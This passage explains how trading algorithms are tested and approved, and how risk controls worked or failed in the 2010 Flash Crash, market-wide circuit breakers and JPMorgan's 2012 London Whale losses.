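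Other firms ran unsophisticated simulations or considered too few market conditions. Some tested their algorithms without a written testing policy, kept poor records of conformance tests or were unclear about who was responsible for each part of a release. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not properly understand how the vendor had developed them. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the technology to question how an algorithm traded.

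All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and their weaknesses were mostly in testing and governance. The FCA warned firms that good controls on orders do not replace testing. Some firms had concentrated on testing whether an algorithm worked reliably, though one that manipulates prices could easily pass such a test. These firms relied mainly on surveillance after the trade to address the risk of market manipulation.

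The review reports its findings as applying to "some", "many" or "most" firms, so a reader can't tell whether a weakness affected two firms or four. It shows how carefully firms prepare for sign-off, but it can't show how often sign-off prevents an accident because it relied largely on the firms' own documents and did not compare algorithms' test results with their later trading.

### Does an algorithm trade as it did in the test?

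Sign-off can replace approval of each order only if the algorithm behaves in the market as it did in testing, the firm recognises when a change makes the old tests unreliable, and the person who signs understands the program. Even then, sign-off would not catch a bad instruction. In 2022, Citigroup's algorithm apparently worked as designed while it sold shares from a basket that a trader had entered by mistake.

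Some firms in the FCA's review tested their algorithms against recorded periods of market stress. The trouble is that recorded prices do not react to the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm buys 500 shares whenever the price rises by a cent. On a recorded day with 40 such rises, it buys 20,000 shares. In a live market, each purchase might itself push the price up by a cent and set off another purchase. If this happens with probability p, each of the original rises leads to an average of

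1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

purchases. With p at 0.5, the algorithm buys 40,000 shares over the day, and with p at 0.9 it buys 200,000. If every purchase sets off another, it never stops. In the recorded test, p is always zero.

Pilot trades take place in a real market but may miss the same fault. An order for 10 shares barely moves the price, so p stays close to zero. FINRA advises increasing the size in steps, which is more useful because the firm may see purchases start to bunch together at 100 or 200 shares. A position limit of 30,000 shares would also stop the loop, even if nobody had foreseen it. A firm could instead simulate other traders who respond to its orders, but it would have to guess how they respond.

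Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. If an algorithm handles n test orders without a fault, and those orders are representative of live ones, the firm can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below roughly 3/n. After a million test orders without a fault, the rate could still be almost three per million. The broker in Beason and Wahal's study sent about 238,000 child orders a day, which at that rate would produce about five faults in seven trading days.

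But simulated orders are easy to generate in large numbers. After a billion without a fault, the same calculation gives a rate of less than one fault in five years, and no human reviewer could examine that many orders. The calculation assumes a fair sample, though, and a billion orders from calm days are weak evidence of how an algorithm would behave in a crisis, when a fault might do the most damage.

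### Small changes

ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Its examples include new decision rules, different order types, new markets, changed risk limits and a replacement data feed. According to the SEC notice, FINRA generally does not count a new data feed as a "significant modification". But FINRA uses that term to decide who must register, and still wants firms to control other changes, so the two definitions do not really conflict. ESMA's broader list is the safer guide for testing, because if a new feed gives prices in pence instead of pounds, unchanged code could read a £20 share as costing £2,000.

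Small changes can also add up. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm only when a single change to its order size exceeds 5%, and staff raise the size by 4% every month. After a year, an order that started at 10,000 shares has grown to about 16,000 without a retest. ESMA warns about this risk, and Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's commentary on the briefing, advises firms to assess the combined effect of successive changes. In this example, the firm could compare each new size with the last one it tested rather than with the previous month's. The second increase would then trigger a retest, because the size would be 8.2% above the tested one.

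Changes that interact are harder to deal with. Twenty small changes can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, any of which might cause trouble that no single change would. A firm only has to test the combination it is about to use, which works if every server runs the version it tested. At Knight, one of the eight servers did not, so even a perfect test of the new code would have missed the problem. The approval therefore has to cover the installed system as well as the code.

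Some firms in the FCA's review had a senior manager approve every change, so nobody had to decide which ones were material. That could work at a small firm, but reviewing 50 changes a day at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours, and the manager might start approving them by reflex, as some traders dismiss pop-up warnings. Other firms checked afterwards for material changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. This takes less of senior managers' time, but the firm may find a mistake only after the algorithm has traded.

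### Programs the approver cannot read

A person who signs off an algorithm without understanding it is mostly confirming that the paperwork is complete. Approvers can understand an algorithm without reading every line of code. An independent tester can try to make it fail, and the approver can study the results and ask what happens if a price is missing or an exchange reports the same trade twice. The FCA saw compliance staff at some firms challenge developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. But such questions tend to be based on the algorithm's description. A description of Knight's new router code would have covered the retail trading program, but not the abandoned function still on a server.

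Models that learn while they trade are a more serious problem. If a model adjusts itself after each of its 10,000 trades a day, the version that the manager approved in the morning is replaced after the first trade, and nobody has tested or approved any of the later versions. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine learning component, but a firm can't retest between trades. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but CMS points out that many AI tools may not allow this.

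A firm can keep a model from changing after it has been tested by not updating it during trading hours. The firm collects the day's data, retrains the model overnight, runs the new version through the same tests and uses it only if someone approves it. The model is then up to a day out of date, which would be acceptable for many strategies but could ruin one that depends on adapting within minutes.

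For a strategy that learns, the firm could approve the learning method and set limits on what the model may do. For instance, the model might have to quote within 0.5% of the market price and hold no more than £1 million of any share. ESMA supports part of this approach in its briefing, where it asks firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design pre-trade controls. Under this approach, the person who signs off no longer knows what the model will do and relies on the limits to keep losses from its mistakes to an amount the firm can bear.

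## The 2010 Flash Crash and market-wide trading halts

Risk limits and human approval both apply to one firm's trading. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and then recovered. The largest seller was a genuine investor whose orders apparently passed every check. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC released their findings on September 30, 2010, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

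### 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes

The market was already weak that day because investors were worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-Mini futures on the S&P 500 had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Regulatory staff did not name the company, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed. Its order was about one and a half times the size of all the E-Mini buy orders then visible.

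The staff wrote that a customer can carry out such a sale through an intermediary, by entering orders by hand, or with an algorithm that takes account of price, time or volume. The customer therefore has to choose "how much human judgment is involved while executing a trade". The fund company chose an algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".

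Only two other single-day sales in the previous 12 months had been this large, and the same company had made one of them. For that sale, it combined manual trading with several algorithms based on price, time and volume. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, an average of less than 250 a minute. On May 6 the program sold 75,000 in 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 a minute.

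### How a volume target speeds up

Brokers often use algorithms that trade in proportion to volume, because heavy trading usually means that the market can absorb more. A target of 9% of volume is modest, since Lehalle (2013) notes in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* that 20% is common. But volume is a poor guide to how much the market can absorb when much of it consists of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

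Suppose that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons. Whoever buys from the program resells, and each contract changes hands k more times within the minute before somebody keeps it. If the program sells sₜ contracts in one minute, in the next it sells

sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + k) × sₜ]

The program starts with 900 contracts, 9% of the original 10,000.

| Resales of each contract (k) | Sold in minute 2 | Sold in minute 3 | Sold in minute 10 | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
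|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 76 |
| 4 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,636 | 47 |
| 9 | 1,710 | 2,439 | 5,862 | 16 |
| 12 | 1,953 | 3,185 | About 20,150 | 10 |

If each contract is resold up to ten times, the program's pace eventually levels off. At 11 or more resales, each contract sold adds more than one to the next minute's sales, so the pace keeps rising until the order is complete. The formula does not include the price, so a crash would not slow the program.

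Lehalle's own model adds a feedback loop between the futures and stock markets. Market makers who have bought futures hedge by selling shares to other market makers, who then hedge by selling futures. This raises futures volume again, so the algorithm's next batch of sales is larger.

High-frequency traders passed contracts to one another on May 6. They first built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The CFTC's economists called this "hot potato volume". The CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* explains that the market could absorb the large order only if there were buyers who would hold the contracts for more than a few seconds.

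The table shows only one cause of the rising volume. Many other investors were also selling on May 6, and their trading would have sped up the program even if nobody had resold its contracts.

Between 2:41 and 2:45:28, the E-Mini fell more than 5%, and by the end of that period the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts. The program had by then sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, at about 6,700 a minute, as prices recovered.

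### A five-second pause

The fall in the E-Mini ended when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in it for five seconds under a system called stop logic. The system is designed around stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, or to buy if it rises to one. When a stop order to sell trades, it can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the system paused the E-Mini if such a chain would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the reopening price.

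After the five-second pause, trading resumed three ticks, or 0.75 points, higher, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. A person can barely read one order in five seconds, so programs must have entered most of the new buy orders.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, and CME Group gives it much of the credit. But the price had also fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) mentions that the same system had paused the E-Mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

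### Shares that traded for a penny

Arbitrageurs spread the selling to the stock market by buying E-Minis and selling either equivalent shares or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the S&P 500. SPY fell by more than 6%.

Many market makers' systems stopped automatically when prices moved past preset thresholds, so that staff could work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost and whether exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not heard about yet. Many firms reduced their quotes, and a significant number withdrew entirely. Some went back to trading by hand but could handle only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

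Each of these pauses was a sensible precaution for the firm that made it, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Dealers also began sending the exchanges small investors' orders that they would normally have filled themselves, which added to the selling there.

In some stocks, only stub quotes remained. Market makers posted these offers, to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000, because a rule required them to always quote both a buying and a selling price. Market orders traded against them. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to Lee, Cheng and Koh in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*.

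Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, because they were made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold at $17 did not. The exchanges chose the 60% cutoff only after the market had closed, so a market maker who bought shares during the crash couldn't know which purchases would stand. Several firms told the staff that this uncertainty discouraged them from trading.

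The exchanges' own safeguards may have worsened the crash. When a stock's price moved too far, the NYSE switched the stock from automatic trading to a slower process, but other exchanges kept trading it. Sellers who did not want to wait sent their orders to those exchanges, where there might be few buyers. The preliminary report also gives the opposite view, that slowing down brought new buyers to the NYSE. Lee and colleagues favour the first explanation and think uneven pauses across the stock, futures and ETF markets may have deepened the crash. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* also found that the division of trading among many venues helped explain the most extreme price moves.

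### How much did the sale matter?

CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day. In the last three and a half minutes of the fall, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

These figures are consistent with the staff's account, but total volume is a poor measure when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Comparing longer-term investors' sales with their purchases is more useful. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts, more than the gap of about 30,000. Without it, the buyers could have absorbed the remaining sales if they had still bought as much, but some probably bought only because the price had dropped so far.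 The program therefore looks like a major cause of the fall, though other investors together sold even more.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied confidential records that identified the account behind each trade. They found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes during the fall much as they had on the previous three days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell.

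High-frequency traders apparently did not panic, but they would never have absorbed the sale. Their usual behaviour may also have made the fall steeper. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of the sales that traded immediately against waiting buy orders. Just before the price dropped to a new level, their share rose to 55%. They were taking the last buy orders before the price moved, which fits the theory of sniping, and they behaved similarly on May 6.

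Simulation studies differ on how much trading speed contributes to flash crashes. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), flash crashes occurred in a simulated market with high-frequency traders but not when all the traders were slow. Lee and colleagues found no direct link between flash crashes and high-frequency trading in their simulation. They blamed strategies that react to the same signals in the same way, along with safeguards that change the rules during trading. Both results depend on how the researchers programmed their traders, so the account records are stronger evidence about May 6.

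Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, presents what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down and left the seller dependent on buyers in one market. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally buy from a large seller and quickly resell in other markets, which connects the seller to buyers there. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that at one point traders could have bought E-Minis for over 1% less than the price at which they could sell SPY. Programs would normally take such a profit almost instantly.

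By one estimate, the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the contracts, by selling at such low prices. That loss gave it a strong reason to want a better check on its own program.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of manipulating the E-Mini for years by spoofing. Hedgeweek reported that his program placed four to six very large sell orders at successive prices, starting at least three or four price levels away from the market. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*, Sarao admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including May 6, 2010. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

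Sarao's admission that he manipulated the market that day does not show that he caused the crash. He switched off the program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied trading by the millisecond and judged it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing could have caused the crash. They supported the staff's explanation that a large, disruptively executed sale hit an already weak market (FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*). Sarao's orders may still have contributed to that weakness by making the supply of E-Minis look larger than it was.

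In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) repeated that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2010 findings, in which the staff traced the first part of the crisis to the E-Mini.

### Which limit would have stopped the program?

Rule 15c3-5 would not have applied to this sale because it does not cover futures. The table uses invented settings to show how the usual kinds of limit would have handled the program.

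| What the limit measures | Example | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each order | 1,000 contracts | Probably none, since it sent hundreds of smaller orders |
| Price of each order | Within 5% of the last trade | None |
| Share of market volume | 20% | None |
| Customer's total exposure | 10% of the portfolio | None, since $4.1 billion is 5.5% of a $75 billion portfolio |
| Price fall since the program started | 2% | Stops it before 2:45, with over half the contracts unsold |
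| Contracts sold per minute | 1,000 | Sells about 13,000 by 2:45 instead of 35,000 |
| Value of the parent order | $1 billion | Blocks it at the start |

The first four limits would have missed the problem because every order was small, fairly priced and affordable. A cap on contracts per minute works because it is a fixed number, whereas a cap set as a share of volume rises with the hot-potato trading, as the program's own target did.

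The price limit is probably the best choice, because it would not have interfered with the sale on a calm day. But if the market had kept falling after the limit stopped the program, the fund company would have been only partly hedged against the losses it feared.

A limit on the parent order would have required someone to approve an exception, but people had already approved this sale. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports the company's statement that its portfolio managers made the decision. The order was genuine and affordable, so a second person who checked only those two things would have approved it. To stop it, the approver would have had to ask how the algorithm worked and notice that it had no price limit on a day when visible buying interest had halved. An experienced futures trader might well have done so.

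Approving each child order would have helped much less, because an approver would have seen a series of ordinary sales of perhaps a few hundred contracts, each near the latest price. After a few minutes the approver might have noticed the falling price and stopped the selling, though a program can also detect a falling price. The company's earlier sale suggests that human traders do better when they control the pace themselves, but that sale also used algorithms that took price into account, so the slower selling was not entirely due to people.

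No check at the fund company or its broker could have dealt with the second half of the crash. The market makers who withdrew could not know how many others were withdrawing. Only the exchanges could halt everyone's trading at once.

### Bands for one stock, breakers for the whole market

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. In 2010, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. would not have halted trading. At its lowest on May 6, the Dow was about 9% below the previous day's close, so the breakers did not trigger.

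The SEC and the exchanges started with trading pauses for single stocks. From June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 stock paused for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause came only after a bad trade had happened. The first one, in Washington Post shares that month, followed a mistaken trade at about twice the market price.

In 2013 the exchanges began to replace these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents such trades by setting a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's average price is $40, its shares can trade only between $38 and $42, so an order to sell at whatever price is available cannot reach a stub quote at one cent. Trading pauses only after 15 seconds at the edge of the band, so a single typing error does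 not stop trading.

The market-wide thresholds changed in the same year. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous close now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends the trading day. On May 6, 2010, the S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point, so the present rule would have stopped the market at around 2:45 and trading would have resumed at about 3:00. Without a halt, most prices had recovered by then. The halt would have prevented most of the trades that the exchanges later cancelled, but the five-second pause in Chicago had apparently been long enough to stop the E-Mini's fall.

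### August 24, 2015

The new bands had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy caused heavy selling at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, most of them ETFs. The S&P 500 fell only about 5% at its worst, so the market-wide breaker did not halt trading.

Some ETFs fell by more than 30% while the shares they held fell far less. A market maker normally prices an ETF by adding up the value of its shares. That morning many NYSE stocks opened late and trading in others was paused. The late openings were partly due to market makers on the floor setting opening prices by hand. With some share prices missing, market makers could not tell what an ETF was worth, and they quoted low prices or none.

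The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose an ETF worth $50 reopens after a pause at $35 because few buyers take part in the auction. With a 10% band centred on $35, nobody can pay more than $38.50. If the price stays at that limit, trading pauses for another five minutes. The ceiling rises to $42.35 after that pause and to about $46.60 after the next, so the ETF can go through three pauses before it gets back to $50. Anyone who sells in the meantime gets less than the ETF is worth, even though many buyers may be willing to pay more.

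This is the clearest US case of halts doing harm. The price bands still stopped shares from trading for a penny, so the day is a better argument for changing how trading reopens than for abolishing pauses. The exchanges later made that change, and other venues now wait for the listing exchange to hold its reopening auction.

### Four halts in ten days

The 7% breaker operated for the first time in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

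| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. Trading stopped everywhere at once and reopened without the confusion of 2015, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days. Whether the halts reduced losses is much less clear. On three of the days the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped, but investors had real news to react to, and nobody knows where prices would have gone without a break.

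The prospect of a trading halt can also cause selling. An investor who plans to sell in the afternoon may sell earlier if a halt looks likely, and this selling pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an extreme example of traders rushing to sell before a halt. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. On January 4, the rule's first day, the index reached both thresholds. On January 7, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. After the pause, it took about two minutes to reach 7%, and the market closed before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Chinese shares had fallen steeply for months in 2015 without such a rule, so some of the selling would have happened anyway, but the rush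 after each pause is hard to explain without the approaching closure.

Something similar happened in the United States on October 27, 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points, or about 4.5%. Less than 25 minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 550 points from the previous close, which ended trading for the day.

In both cases the second threshold was only two or three percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market until the next day. Under the current US rule the gap is six points and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes, so investors have less reason to rush to sell. This may be why no second halt followed the first on any of the four days in March 2020 when trading was halted, though four days are too few to be sure.

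Halts also depend on software. On June 3, 2024, a fault in the data system that publishes price bands for NYSE-listed stocks triggered trading pauses in about 40 of them. Some Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which had been trading above $600,000, sold for $185.10, which correct bands would have prevented. The NYSE cancelled the trades.

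## JPMorgan's London Whale losses and the power to waive limits

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's software showed that a portfolio of credit derivatives had pushed the bank over its risk limits. Managers had to enforce these limits, which, unlike a hard block or a trading halt, could not stop trades automatically. Over the next three months, they instead raised one limit, adopted a model that halved the reported risk and let other breaches continue. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion.

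The limits applied to total exposure, so they were not pre-trade controls and could not reject an order. The traders dealt with other firms at a human pace and built the position over weeks, so managers had plenty of time to act.

The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in March 2013. The bank's own task force had published a report in January. Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review* that the task force described its views on Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, as consistent with Dimon's own. That is a good reason to be wary of its verdict on senior management, but there is less reason to doubt its findings about the bank's spreadsheets, because they embarrassed the bank.

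### What the traders bought and sold

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller pays compensation if the company defaults. A credit default swap index covers a group of companies, often 125, in one contract. Traders quote the fee, called the credit spread, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). At a spread of 100 basis points, protection on $100 million of debt costs $1 million a year.

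When investors become more worried about defaults, spreads rise and anyone who has already sold protection loses money. Suppose a trader sold five years of protection on $100 million at 100 basis points and the spread rises to 101. A new seller would now collect an extra $10,000 a year, or $50,000 over five years, so the trader's contract is worth about $50,000 less. This is the position's credit-spread sensitivity, known as CS01. (The exact figure is a little lower because of interest rates and possible defaults.)

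JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders used credit indices, at first mainly to make money if companies got into trouble, so that the gains would offset some of the bank's losses on loans. In late 2011, senior managers told the CIO to reduce the capital its portfolio tied up. Closing positions would have been expensive, so the traders mostly added new ones meant to offset the old ones. The portfolio's net size rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. One of the traders, Bruno Iksil, dealt in such large amounts that people at other firms called him the London Whale.

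### Value at risk

JPMorgan's limits used a 95% one-day value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20.

A simple way to calculate VaR is to work out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the past 100 days. Suppose the six largest losses were $14 million, $11 million, $9 million, $8 million, $7 million and $6 million. The portfolio would have lost more than $6 million on five of the 100 days, so its VaR is $6 million. If the largest loss had been $140 million, the VaR would still be $6 million.

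A bank can therefore lose more than its VaR. In the last quarter of 2024, JPMorgan's trading losses exceeded its VaR on two days, and one loss was 262% of the estimate, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps*. Regulators compare losses with a 99% VaR, so even an accurate model has roughly a one-in-eight chance of two or more such days in a quarter. People also call these days VaR breaches, but in the January 2012 breach, the VaR itself exceeded the limit that managers had set for it.

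### A temporary increase and a new model

The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. From January 16, the credit portfolio pushed the VaR of both the CIO and the bank over their limits for four days in a row. Under JPMorgan's policy, a unit in breach had to cut its exposure immediately unless those who had set the limit and those bound by it all agreed to an exception.

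Dimon and John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, agreed to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until January 31, and the CIO's own limit went up to $105 million. Dimon's entire email was "I approve". According to the request, a new VaR model was almost ready and would cut the CIO's figure by about 44%. This implied that the increase would be needed for only about a week and that the breach would end without anyone selling anything.

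The bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the traders, approved the new model on January 30. The new model changed the reported risk of the same portfolio.

| CIO's VaR | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| Average, January to March 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

The $132 million exceeded even the temporary limit. The bank's limit returned to $125 million on schedule, but by then this made no difference. The CIO now had $29 million of room under its old $95 million limit, enough to increase its measured risk by 44%.

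JPMorgan changed models unusually quickly. In Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012), Lesley Daniels Webster, a former head of market risk at JPMorgan, said that banks usually ran a new model alongside the old one for about three months before relying on it. Another former risk manager there thought that a change large enough to halve VaR would probably need the chief risk officer's approval. If JPMorgan had waited three months, the old model would have stayed in use until the end of April, and the CIO would have been over its limit for most of that time.

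JPMorgan abandoned the new model in May and published the old model's higher average VaR for the first quarter. At the end of March, the CIO's VaR under the old model was $186 million, almost twice the limit.

### Errors in the spreadsheet

A CIO employee who had never built a VaR model designed the new one. It ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers knew this and approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate it, but it did not. The task force thought pressure to finish quickly may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook such problems.

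One formula was simply wrong. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

Intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

Actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

Dividing by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average halves every change, because the sum is always twice the average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the result is 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of the intended 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations repeats the task force's estimate that the error probably muted volatility "by a factor of two" and so lowered the VaR.

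The spreadsheet error may not account for the whole drop in reported risk from $132 million to $66 million. The task force could not establish when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument, and the new model also used a different method from the old one. Nobody has shown that the error was deliberate. But if a mistake had doubled the reported risk, the CIO would have been far over its limit and someone would surely have looked for the cause. This mistake lowered the reported risk, as everyone wanted, and it took more than three months to find.

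### More than 330 breaches

JPMorgan calculated other measures for the portfolio besides VaR. Between January 1 and April 30, 2012, the CIO breached its risk limits and advisories (softer warning levels) more than 330 times, or about four times per trading day. One large position can breach several limits at once and stay over them for weeks, so the number of separate problems was smaller.

| Measure | What the software reported | What followed |
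|---|---|---|
| VaR: loss exceeded on one day in 20 | Over the $95 million limit from January 16 | A temporary increase, then the new model |
| CS01: loss if every spread moves by one basis point | Over the $5 million limit by about 100% in January, 270% in early February and more than 1,000% in mid-April | Traders kept adding to the position, and risk staff planned to replace the limit |
| Loss if every spread rises by a tenth | Over the $200 million limit on March 22 | The head of the CIO stopped the trading the next day |
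| Comprehensive risk measure: an extreme loss over a year | $6.3 billion, in early March | A senior CIO risk manager called the numbers "garbage" |

A CS01 of $5 million means a loss of $5 million for each basis point that credit spreads widen, which is the exposure from selling five years of protection on about $10 billion of debt. By mid-April the CIO stood to lose more than $55 million per basis point.

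The $6.3 billion estimate was very close to the eventual loss. That was partly luck, because the measure was designed to describe a once-in-a-thousand-years outcome. Still, the estimate was much larger than previous ones, and the risk manager responded by questioning the calculation. It would have been reasonable to freeze the position while checking the calculation.

JPMorgan also had advisories on the portfolio's losses, but these were not much use because they depended on the traders' own valuations. As losses grew, the traders increasingly valued their positions at the most favourable prices they could defend, and sometimes at even more favourable ones. In July the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million to correct the valuations.

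Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, told the London traders on March 23 to stop trading. Her order stopped the portfolio from growing, but the existing positions were too large to sell without moving the price. By the end of March, the portfolio had lost about $1.4 billion, on the corrected figures. More than three-quarters of the $6.2 billion loss came later, including $415 million on April 10 alone. On April 13, Dimon dismissed the press coverage as a "tempest in a teapot".

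### The managers' defence

The managers had better arguments than a reader might expect from the 330 breaches. The CIO had started work on the new VaR model in 2011, well before the January breach, partly because it thought the old model overstated the risk. Banks need to be able to replace bad models, and a more accurate model may well give a lower estimate of risk.

They also had a point about CS01. It assumes that every spread moves by the same amount, but when markets are nervous, the spreads of risky companies usually rise much more than those of safe ones. Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, told the bank's regulator in April that the unit was working on more sensible and detailed limits to replace CS01.

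Suppose traders have bought protection on risky companies, at a spread of 600 basis points, and sold it on safer companies, at a spread of 100. They then double the amount they have sold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per basis point on risky companies | $2 million | $2 million |
| Loss per basis point on safer companies | $6 million | $12 million |
| Result if all spreads rise by one basis point | −$4 million | −$10 million |
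| Result if all spreads rise by 10% | +$60 million | Zero |
| Result if only the safer companies' spreads rise, by 20 basis points | −$120 million | −$240 million |

The extra sales raise the portfolio's CS01 from below its $5 million limit to $10 million, but they also leave the portfolio perfectly balanced if spreads rise in proportion. A trader could honestly describe the breach as a sign of good hedging, and a rule blocking any trade that increased CS01 would have prevented the hedge.

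This defence is flawed because the hedge works only if the two groups of spreads keep moving together. If they do not, the position exposed is now twice as large, as the last row shows. The CIO's losses came from positions that were supposed to offset each other and stopped doing so. By March, the portfolio had also broken the limit based on a 10% rise in spreads, the kind of measure that suited the managers' argument.

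JPMorgan admitted that its limits were out of date. International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings* quotes Michael Cavanagh, who led the bank's task force, as saying that they "were not granular enough" and that the approval and introduction of the new model had been "poorly done". The VaR limit covered the whole CIO, and the credit portfolio had no size limit of its own. A cap on how much of each index the CIO could hold would not have needed a model.

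The managers' criticism of the CS01 limit was a reason to write a new one, but they did not finish it before the losses became public. Until then they ignored the old limit, so they never had to say how much risk would be too much. If they had thought $5 million was too low, they could have proposed $10 million in January and explained why. They would then have had to give a new explanation in early February, when CS01 passed $18 million.

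At the Senate hearing, Drew said that the flawed VaR model and the traders' misleading valuations had undermined her oversight. This is partly fair, since both made the portfolio look safer, but it does not explain the response to CS01, which was calculated differently and was over its limit from early January.

### Fines of more than $1 billion

On January 14, 2013, JPMorgan agreed to orders from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of its main US bank. The company said in a filing that many of the required changes matched recommendations from its task force and a committee of its board. The task force had found that Dimon could have better tested what he was told. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), an early set of slides from the task force, had already described the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation in the first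 quarter as poor.

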